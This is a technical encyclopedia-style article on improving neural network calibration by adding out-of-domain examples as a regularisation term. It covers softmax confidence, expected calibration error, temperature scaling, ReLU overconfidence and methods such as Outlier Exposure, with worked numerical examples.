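# Using out-of-domain examples as a regularisation term to improve neural network calibration

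## Calibration and overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

Using out-of-domain examples as a regularisation term trains neural network classifiers so that the confidence they assign to a prediction comes closer to how often such predictions are right. A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Ordinary training uses labelled inputs from a single source, the classifier's domain. These methods also use inputs from elsewhere, such as random noise, other image collections or distorted copies of the training images. They add a weighted quantity, called a regularisation term, to the main training loss. This term depends on the network's output for the out-of-domain inputs, and it influences what the network learns alongside the main loss.

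A neural network's confidence matters when a system uses a fallback for low-confidence predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the examples of a car that should rely on its other sensors to decide whether to brake when its camera network is unsure, and a diagnostic system that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Neither fallback works if the network is highly confident in wrong answers, and many networks are most prone to this on inputs unlike their training data.

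### Softmax confidence and cross-entropy

For $K$ classes, the last layer of a classifier produces $K$ numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network predicts "cat" with 84% confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them.

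Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a cat and 2.17 if it is a dog. Suppose that 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show cats and the rest show dogs. A network that always gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on such pictures has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39. Only the true class probabilities minimise the expected cross-entropy, so with unlimited data and perfect optimisation the network would be calibrated.

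A large network can correctly classify almost every example in a finite training set. It can then lower the loss further by enlarging the differences between logits, which raises its confidence on examples it already gets right. Guo and colleagues observed the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, where the cross-entropy on test images rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical results on logistic regression in which calibration does not worsen steadily as the number of parameters grows.

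### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the predictions it makes at 70% confidence, 70% are right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

No test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.7 to check this directly. The usual estimate, the expected calibration error (ECE), therefore groups $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

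$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Take ten predictions and bins of width 0.2, of which only the top three contain anything.

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.55 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
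| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.275. Over all ten predictions, the mean confidence is 0.795 and the accuracy is 0.70, a difference of 0.095. The ECE is larger because it sums the absolute gap in each bin, so the underconfidence of the middle bin does not cancel the overconfidence of the top one.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Merging the lower two bins gives an ECE of 0.255 for the same predictions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) name this sensitivity as a major limitation of the measure, along with its unreliability on small test sets. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. On ten equally common classes, a program that always assigns 10% to each class is right 10% of the time and has an ECE of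 zero. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make this point about any model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input. Reports of ECE should therefore include accuracy.

Networks of the 2010s were clearly overconfident on in-domain test images. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.165 on CIFAR-100 for a 110-layer ResNet, a standard image classifier of the time. By contrast, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three more recent image models with heavier pretraining and regularisation, were underconfident on ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094.

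### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax, without changing the trained network. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change.

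One chooses the temperature $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy on a held-out set of labelled in-domain examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem is convex in $1/T$ and has a single best value as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. If the network makes no mistakes, which can easily happen by luck on a small held-out set, the best temperature is zero and every confidence becomes 100%. Requiring $T \geq 1$ prevents the temperature from falling to zero.

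The method is simple and works very well in-domain, reducing the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013 and that of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016. Any method that changes the training itself has to improve on these figures enough to justify the extra effort, or else give better-calibrated confidence on inputs that the held-out set does not represent.

### Why the training loss is silent about other inputs

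Cross-entropy is an average over training examples, so it constrains the network's output only where those examples lie. Two cat-and-dog classifiers could give the same probabilities for every photograph of a cat or dog but differ on a picture of television static, where one assigns 99% to "cat" and the other assigns 50% to each class. Their training and in-domain test losses would be identical, and more data from the same source would not distinguish them.

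Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, put this in a formula. They treat any input $x$ as coming either from the in-domain distribution $i$ or from an out-of-domain distribution $o$, so that

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, i)\, p(i \mid x) + p(y \mid x, o)\, p(o \mid x).$$

Ordinary training estimates $p(y \mid x, i)$ but treats it as $p(y \mid x)$. When $x$ almost certainly comes from outside the domain, $p(o \mid x)$ is close to 1 and the term $p(y \mid x, o)\,p(o \mid x)$ dominates, but the training examples give no information about it. The architecture and optimiser therefore determine the network's output on such inputs, and confidence there is seldom low. Meinke and Hein plotted the confidence of a normally trained network on a toy problem with two classes in the plane, and found it high everywhere except in a narrow strip along the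 class boundary. Earlier, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its mean confidence was 91%.

### ReLU networks far from the origin

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of a very common class of networks must become extreme far enough from the training data. These networks combine fully connected, convolutional or residual layers with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

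If we fix which ReLU units are on and which are off, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, so the whole network has the form $f(x) = Vx + a$. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions.

For any input $x$, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray as $\alpha$ grows. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

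Within that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. It is a straight line in $\alpha$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose line is steepest. Its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x \rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}},$$

and because every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x \rangle$ is negative, each exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1. With two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.2, the confidence is 55% at $\alpha = 1$, 88% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$. Temperature scaling only postpones this. At $T = 2$ the network reaches the same 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$.

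The theorem holds for "almost any" direction because two classes may tie for the steepest line. To make ties rare, it assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. A more serious limitation is that images have bounded pixel values, so a ray soon leaves the set of possible images and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for photographed house numbers. Bounding the pixel values gave these networks very little protection, since between 98.7% and 99.9% of the enlarged images still received more than 95% confidence after they were forced back into the permitted range.

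Some architectures behave differently. In networks of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near stored points, confidence falls towards $1/K$ far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations separately for each input, prevents this by keeping the logits bounded. Batch normalisation may not prevent it, because it relies on statistics of the training data. Even bounded logits can, however, produce very high confidence, since a gap of 10 between two logits gives 99.995%.

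### Three separate goals

Unfamiliar inputs are of two kinds, so "better confidence on unfamiliar inputs" can mean different things. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish shifted inputs, such as blurred or rotated test images, whose true label is still one of the known classes, from unrelated inputs, which have no correct label. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the unrelated kind with a picture of a bird given to a network that classifies cats and dogs. Good confidence estimates on ordinary test inputs, on shifted inputs and on unrelated inputs are therefore three separate goals, and a method can meet one while missing the others.

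In-domain calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy on new inputs from the training distribution. Temperature scaling largely achieves it.

A classifier stays calibrated under shift when its average confidence falls by as much as its accuracy. If it is right on 90% of clean photographs and 60% of blurred ones, its average confidence on the blurred ones should be about 60%. An average of 90% would make it overconfident by 30 percentage points, and 20% would make it underconfident by 40.

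A temperature fitted on clean data helps only up to a point on unfamiliar inputs, because the single number $T$ contains no information about shifts absent from the data used to fit it. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to CIFAR-10. Across these versions, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, but the 75th percentile was still 0.180 (0.288 without scaling). On a set of advertising data, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling also raised the ECE of EVA by 0.034 under the strongest distortions of ImageNet. For satellite images under heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

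Low confidence on unrelated inputs is a different requirement, because no prediction on them can be right. Strict calibration would require zero confidence, but the largest of $K$ probabilities is always at least $1/K$, so the practical aim is to get close to $1/K$. Ordinary networks do not achieve this. Most of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues compared on a handwritten-digit task still gave high confidence on data unlike anything in training.

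These goals can conflict. A term that pushes confidence towards $1/K$ on every slightly unusual input would improve calibration on unrelated inputs but worsen it on shifted ones, many of which the network still classifies correctly. In a large comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in-domain. The effect of shift also depends on the network's initial calibration. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly corrects a network that starts out underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a shifted version of the ImageNet test set, the ECE of the newer models in the study by Hekler and colleagues fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Lowering confidence on all inputs would probably help the older models but could easily hurt the newer ones.

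### Good ranking with bad calibration

Much of the research on out-of-domain inputs measures detection instead of calibration. The standard score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of inputs a detector flags correctly against the share it flags wrongly at every threshold. The area can also be read as a probability, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states this interpretation along with its treatment of ties. When the score is the model's confidence, the area is the chance that a random in-domain input scores higher than a random out-of-domain one, with a tie counting as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

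Suppose a ten-class digit classifier gives five in-domain digits confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and classifies three of them correctly. It gives five photographs of furniture confidences of 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Every digit gets a higher confidence than every photograph, so the AUROC is 1. But the mean confidence on the digits is 0.97 against an accuracy of 0.60, and the mean on the furniture is 0.92 where 0.10 would be appropriate. Halving all ten confidences would change the calibration but not the AUROC, which depends only on their order.

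Trained networks can be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones and still be overconfident on them. In the digit experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, confidence separated digits from uniform noise with an AUROC of 0.99, but the mean confidence on the noise was 83%. Hein and colleagues trained a network on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUROC was 0.938, and the mean confidence on the photographs was 73%.

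Correct confidences can also lower the AUROC. A calibrated classifier should give 50% confidence to an in-domain smudged digit that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and may give 95% to a shifted image of a 3 that is slightly blurred but still obvious. This pair lowers the AUROC because the in-domain digit gets the lower confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes a related criticism of detectors based on uncertainty, which treat an uncertain prediction as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution. A gain in AUROC is therefore evidence about detection, and checking whether confidence has moved closer to accuracy requires a calibration measure or, for unrelated inputs, the confidence itself.

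### The general form of the loss

If in-domain examples leave the output elsewhere undetermined, the direct response is to put examples from elsewhere into the loss. Methods that do so share one form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}} \bigl[ -\log p(y \mid x) \bigr]}_{\text{cross-entropy in-domain}} \; + \; \lambda \, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{out}} \bigl[ R(p(\cdot \mid z)) \bigr]}_{\text{term on out-of-domain examples}}$$

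Here $R$ is a penalty on the network's prediction for an out-of-domain example $z$, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Hein and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$, with half of each training batch drawn from the original data and half from noise. Meinke and Hein interpret $\lambda$ as the ratio of the prior probability of an out-of-domain input to that of an in-domain one. In principle, its value should reflect how harmful an overconfident mistake would be, but they also set it to 1 in their experiments.

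The methods differ in which examples they use and which property of the prediction they penalise, and the first choice restricts the second. An unrelated example has no correct label, so $R$ can only concern the shape of the prediction, for instance its distance from equal probabilities for all classes. Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class for out-of-domain inputs and use the cross-entropy with that class as the label. If a shifted example has a known label, $R$ can measure calibration directly by comparing confidence with correctness. Some terms depend on several inputs at once, such as a pair of in-domain and out-of-domain examples, or whole batches from different domains.

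Like the cross-entropy, the added term acts directly only at the points where it has examples. Elsewhere, the network's confidence still depends on its architecture. Rashid and colleagues plotted the confidence of a network trained with such a term on a two-class toy problem. Confidence dropped just outside the training data, as intended, but became high again farther out.

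## Training for uniform predictions on out-of-domain examples

The simplest out-of-domain terms train the network to give each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ on inputs outside its domain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed such a loss for image classifiers. A year later, the Outlier Exposure method applied nearly the same loss to large collections of real images and text. In 2019, Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control added a second term on the in-domain examples. All three methods date from the time of small image classifiers trained from scratch, but later papers still build on their loss or use it as a baseline.

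### The KL divergence from the uniform distribution

Lee and colleagues add one term to the cross-entropy and call the sum the confidence loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}} \bigl[ -\log p(y \mid x) \bigr] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{out}} \bigl[ \text{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\bigr) \bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/K$, and the weight $\beta$ plays the part of $\lambda$ in the general form. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and it is zero only when they are identical. With the uniform distribution in first place it becomes

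$$\text{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k - \log K.$$

The last part, $\log K$, is constant, so it does not affect training. The rest is the network's cross-entropy averaged over all classes, treating each in turn as the correct one. The term therefore has the same effect as giving every out-of-domain example a random label.

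For the cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the divergence is 0.74. Its slope with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, which gives 0.51 for cat, −0.22 for dog and −0.29 for fox. A training step moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope, so it lowers the logit for cat and raises the other two. The slopes are zero when all three logits are equal.

Lee and colleagues use $\text{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p)$, which keeps growing as the network becomes more confident, whereas $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \mathcal{U})$ levels off. Suppose a ten-class network gives 99% to one class and divides the rest equally among the others. Raising the top probability to 99.99% increases $\text{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p)$ from 3.82 to 7.96. It increases $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \mathcal{U})$ only from 2.22 to 2.30, and that divergence can never exceed $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

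### The best prediction at a single input

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, training could choose the prediction at each input $x$ separately. Let $\pi_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an in-domain input at $x$, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of in-domain and out-of-domain training examples there. For a prediction $q$, the contribution of $x$ to the loss is, up to a constant,

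$$-p_{\text{in}} \sum_k \pi_k \log q_k - \beta\, p_{\text{out}} \sum_k \frac{1}{K} \log q_k = -\sum_k a_k \log q_k, \qquad a_k = p_{\text{in}}\, \pi_k + \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{out}}}{K}.$$

The probabilities $q_k$ must add up to one. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when the ratio $a_k / q_k$ is the same for every class, so each $q_k$ is proportional to $a_k$. Dividing by the total of the $a_k$ gives

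$$q_k = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\, \pi_k + \beta\, p_{\text{out}} / K}{p_{\text{in}} + \beta\, p_{\text{out}}}.$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same result as a weighted average. The optimal prediction is $\pi_k$ times the probability that $x$ is in-domain, plus $1/K$ times the probability that it is not. This is Meinke and Hein's decomposition with $1/K$ replacing the unknown class probabilities outside the domain.

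The optimal confidence depends on $\beta$, $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ only through the ratio $r = \beta\, p_{\text{out}} / p_{\text{in}}$. For ten classes and a true probability of 0.95 for the predicted class, the optimal confidence is as follows.

| Ratio $r$ | Optimal confidence | Shortfall against in-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.942 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.077 |
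| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.177 | 0.773 |
| 100 | 0.108 | 0.842 |

The value of 0.78 at $r = 0.25$ is the share of training examples at this point, weighted by $\beta$, whose label is the most likely class. In-domain examples make up 80% of the weighted total and out-of-domain examples 20%. The most likely class is the label of 95% of the in-domain examples and 10% of the randomly labelled out-of-domain ones, which gives $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.78$. The network is calibrated for a mix of inputs with $\beta$ out-of-domain examples for every in-domain one, but not for in-domain inputs alone, on which it is right 95% of the time.

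### Overlap causes underconfidence in-domain

In general, the shortfall in confidence on an in-domain input is

$$\pi_k - q_k = \frac{r}{1+r} \left( \pi_k - \frac{1}{K} \right).$$

The regularisation term has no effect on the optimal predictions where there are no out-of-domain examples. If the two sets of training examples never overlap, the ideal network therefore keeps its in-domain calibration and gives each class a probability of $1/K$ on the out-of-domain examples, whatever the value of $\beta$. Where the sets overlap, the in-domain predictions become underconfident, and a larger $\beta$ makes this worse. For example, at a point where $p_{\text{out}}$ is a quarter of $p_{\text{in}}$, the optimal confidence is 0.86 for $\beta = 0.5$, 0.78 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.67 for $\beta = 2$.

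Overlap is hard to avoid when the outliers are a large collection of photographs from the web. If the classifier is trained on cats, dogs and trucks, the outliers will include other pictures of cats, dogs and trucks. Where the two sets overlap, the added term acts like label smoothing, a common technique that mixes each training label with the uniform distribution. The formula for $q_k$ is the label smoothing formula with a uniform share of $r/(1+r)$, or 20% in the example above.

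Temperature scaling can correct this underconfidence only on average. Suppose half of the in-domain inputs have $r = 0$ and the other half have $r = 0.25$, with 95% accuracy in both halves. The confidences are then 0.95 and 0.78. Any temperature low enough to raise the second half's confidence to 0.95 would make the first half overconfident.

The overlap does not change the ranking of the classes at each input, because the term adds the same amount to every $a_k$. In the ideal case, accuracy therefore stays the same. However, the overlap can change how inputs rank by confidence. A clear image in an overlapping region may get lower confidence than an ambiguous one elsewhere, which makes confidence a poorer guide to in-domain errors.

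Real networks only approximate the optimum. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to it can be infinitely slow and that a network's architecture and training introduce biases. A network also uses the same weights for all inputs, so a term that flattens its predictions on outliers can flatten them on nearby in-domain inputs, even if the two distributions don't overlap. This flattening can improve in-domain calibration only if the network starts out overconfident.

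### What Lee and colleagues tested

Lee and colleagues found that the added term did not lower accuracy, which had been a concern of theirs. With a 13-layer VGGNet, an image classifier, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on photographed house numbers and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10. They used each dataset as the source of out-of-domain examples for the other. The gains in detection did not always extend to other kinds of image. They also trained a generator to produce out-of-domain examples close to the in-domain data.

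Lee and colleagues' experiments measured only how well confidence separated in-domain from out-of-domain images, despite the words "confidence-calibrated" in the paper's title. They tried 21 values of $\beta$ between 0 and 2 and chose the one with the lowest detection error on a validation set, which included 1,000 images set aside from each out-of-domain dataset. The best value for detection may be too high for in-domain calibration, because underconfidence on familiar images barely affects detection as long as the outliers receive even less confidence. They named network calibration as a direction for future work.

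### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the uniform target and changed the source of the examples. Their method trains on a large auxiliary dataset of outliers, meaning examples from outside the classifier's domain, and tests on outliers from other datasets. For classification, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}} \bigl[ -\log p(y \mid x) \bigr] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{out}} \Bigl[ -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x) \Bigr].$$

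The second expectation is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction. It differs from the KL divergence only by the constant $\log K$, so for $\lambda = \beta$ and the same examples, the loss has the same gradients and optimum as that of Lee and colleagues. When some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform target with the class frequencies, but they found the uniform target good enough for their own datasets.

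They matched the outliers to the type and resolution of the in-domain data:

- Classifiers of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 trained with 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web.
- Classifiers of Tiny ImageNet (objects in 200 classes) and Places365 (scenes in 365 classes) trained with pictures from ImageNet-22K, an image collection with about 22,000 classes.
- Text classifiers trained with sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

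Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K. Removing the CIFAR images prevents the same image from being both a labelled example and an outlier. It does not remove other photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles, so some overlap, in the sense of the previous formula, probably remained.

The combined loss is used to fine-tune an already trained network. For CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a Wide Residual Network, a type of image classifier, for 100 epochs (passes through the in-domain training set) at an initial learning rate of 0.1. They then fine-tuned all its weights with the combined loss for 10 epochs at an initial rate of 0.001. The text classifiers needed only 2 epochs of fine-tuning. Because the in-domain set determines the length of an epoch, fine-tuning the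 image networks often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images.

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these values early on using artificial outliers, such as uniform noise, averages of two training images and images cut into 16 shuffled squares. They looked for a weight with a negligible effect on accuracy. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they did not tune it to the outliers used in the tests.

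Detection improved on every image and text dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.649 to 0.922 for Tiny ImageNet. The classification error on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers lowered it to 4.26% and improved detection further, but Hendrycks and colleagues preferred fine-tuning because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

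### The calibration experiment

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration. They held out 5,000 training images for each of three datasets and 10,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and trained a classifier on the rest of each dataset. They then fine-tuned a copy of each classifier with Outlier Exposure, and fitted separate temperatures to the original and the copy on the held-out in-domain images. The baseline was therefore the original classifier after temperature scaling.

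They describe a test set with equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain images, where every prediction on an out-of-domain image counted as wrong. They used three measures. The mean absolute calibration error is the ECE with bins of about 100 predictions each instead of bins of equal width. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. For the ten predictions in the earlier ECE example, the RMS calibration error is 0.298 and the ECE is 0.275.

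Their soft F1 score treats one minus the confidence $c_i$ as the predicted probability of a mistake. With $m_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, it is

$$F = \frac{2 \sum_i (1 - c_i)\, m_i}{\sum_i \bigl( (1 - c_i) + m_i \bigr)}.$$

The score is 1 if all correct predictions have full confidence and all wrong ones have zero confidence. It measures how well confidence separates correct from wrong predictions as well as calibration, so a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every prediction 70% confidence scores only 0.3.

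| In-domain dataset | RMS error, temperature only | RMS error, with outliers | Mean absolute error, temperature only | Mean absolute error, with outliers | Soft F1, temperature only | Soft F1, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.223 | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.024 | 0.521 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.194 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.399 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.147 | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.065 | 0.528 | 0.658 |
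| Tiny ImageNet | 0.120 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.629 | 0.722 |

The mean absolute error fell by 42% to 78%, with the largest improvement on house numbers, where the network could tell digits from outliers almost perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the errors further by rescaling the confidence from the range between $1/K$ and 1 to the range between 0 and 1:

$$c' = \frac{c - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

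After rescaling, a uniform prediction counts as zero confidence. With both rescaling and training on outliers, the RMS calibration error fell to 0.030 on house numbers and 0.067 on CIFAR-10. It stayed at 0.069 on Tiny ImageNet, where a uniform prediction has a confidence of only $1/K = 0.005$ before rescaling.

The published errors do not fit well with the stated equal split between in-domain images and outliers. With ten classes, every outlier has a confidence of at least 0.1 and an accuracy of zero. If half of the test images were outliers, they would add at least 0.05 to the average excess of confidence over accuracy. To reach the error of 0.024 on house numbers, the model would then have to be underconfident on in-domain images by more than 5 percentage points, which the fitted temperature should have prevented. One outlier for every five in-domain images, the ratio in the paper's detection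 tests, would lower the minimum contribution to 0.017 and make the reported error plausible. The improvement is large under either ratio, but its size depends on the mixture.

### What a mixed test can show

The experiment is good evidence that Outlier Exposure lowers confidence on unrelated images from datasets not used in training, and that temperature scaling on in-domain data does not do this by itself. It cannot show whether in-domain calibration improved, because it uses a single score for both kinds of image, and a large gain on outliers could outweigh a loss on in-domain images.

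A ten-class network might be right on 95% of in-domain images with an average confidence of 0.95, and give unrelated images an average confidence of 0.70. If the two groups fall into separate bins and every prediction on an unrelated image counts as wrong, the ECE on an equal mixture is half of 0.70, or 0.35. If training with outliers lowers the two confidences to 0.85 and 0.15 and in-domain accuracy stays the same, the mixed ECE falls to 0.125 even though the in-domain ECE rises from 0 to 0.10.

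Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how common outliers are in use. If they make up 1% of the inputs, the same training raises the mixed ECE from 0.007 to about 0.10. The two networks have equal mixed ECE when about 15% of the inputs are outliers. Refitting the temperature, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, should remove much of any average in-domain underconfidence, but confirming this would require separate scores for in-domain inputs and outliers.

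The test also contains no shifted images, for which low confidence can be wrong, so a network can have a low mixed calibration error and still fail on them. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on shifted inputs by more than 10% across their datasets. They attribute the loss to training for high uncertainty over a large set of inputs, which is consistent with the formula for the optimum. A heavily blurred image of a cat may lie where in-domain training examples are extremely rare. The optimal prediction there is nearly uniform, with very small differences between the classes, so even a small error in the network's approximation can change the predicted class.

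### Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control

If a uniform target makes a network underconfident on familiar inputs, a second term can push its confidence back up. Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control, a method from 2019, penalises the squared difference between the network's training accuracy $A_{\text{tr}}$ and its average confidence on in-domain examples:

$$\lambda_1 \Bigl( A_{\text{tr}} - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in}} \bigl[ \max_k p_k(x) \bigr] \Bigr)^2$$

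"Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control" keeps the uniform target for outliers but replaces the KL divergence with the sum of the absolute differences between each $p_k$ and $1/K$. For ten classes this sum is at most 1.8, so the penalty on a very confident prediction levels off instead of growing without limit. The loss also includes a term that pushes the network's average confidence on the training data towards its training accuracy. Training with both terms detected outliers better than Outlier Exposure on image and text tasks, and adding detectors that work on the trained network improved the results further.

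The control term directly penalises the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only on average. Lowering all ten confidences in the earlier ECE example by 0.095 would make their mean equal to the accuracy and reduce this kind of penalty to zero. The ECE would still be 0.255, because the top bin would remain overconfident and the others underconfident.

The control term's target is also the accuracy on the training set, which can be much higher than the accuracy on new inputs. If a network classifies 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 75% of new ones, the term pulls its average training confidence towards 0.999. This may counteract the underconfidence due to outliers, but it can also preserve the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. Accuracy on held-out examples would be a safer target, but those examples could not then be used for training.

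### Later changes to the target and the output

Later methods have mostly kept the auxiliary outliers but changed the uniform target. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) criticises the uniform target for treating all classes equally, even when an outlier shares features with one of them. A picture of a lynx, for example, has more in common with the class "cat" than with "truck". Its proposed loss allows higher logits for the related classes. *AOE* (2026) recalibrates the outliers' labels because a uniform target shrinks the relative differences between logits, an effect the paper calls over-softening.

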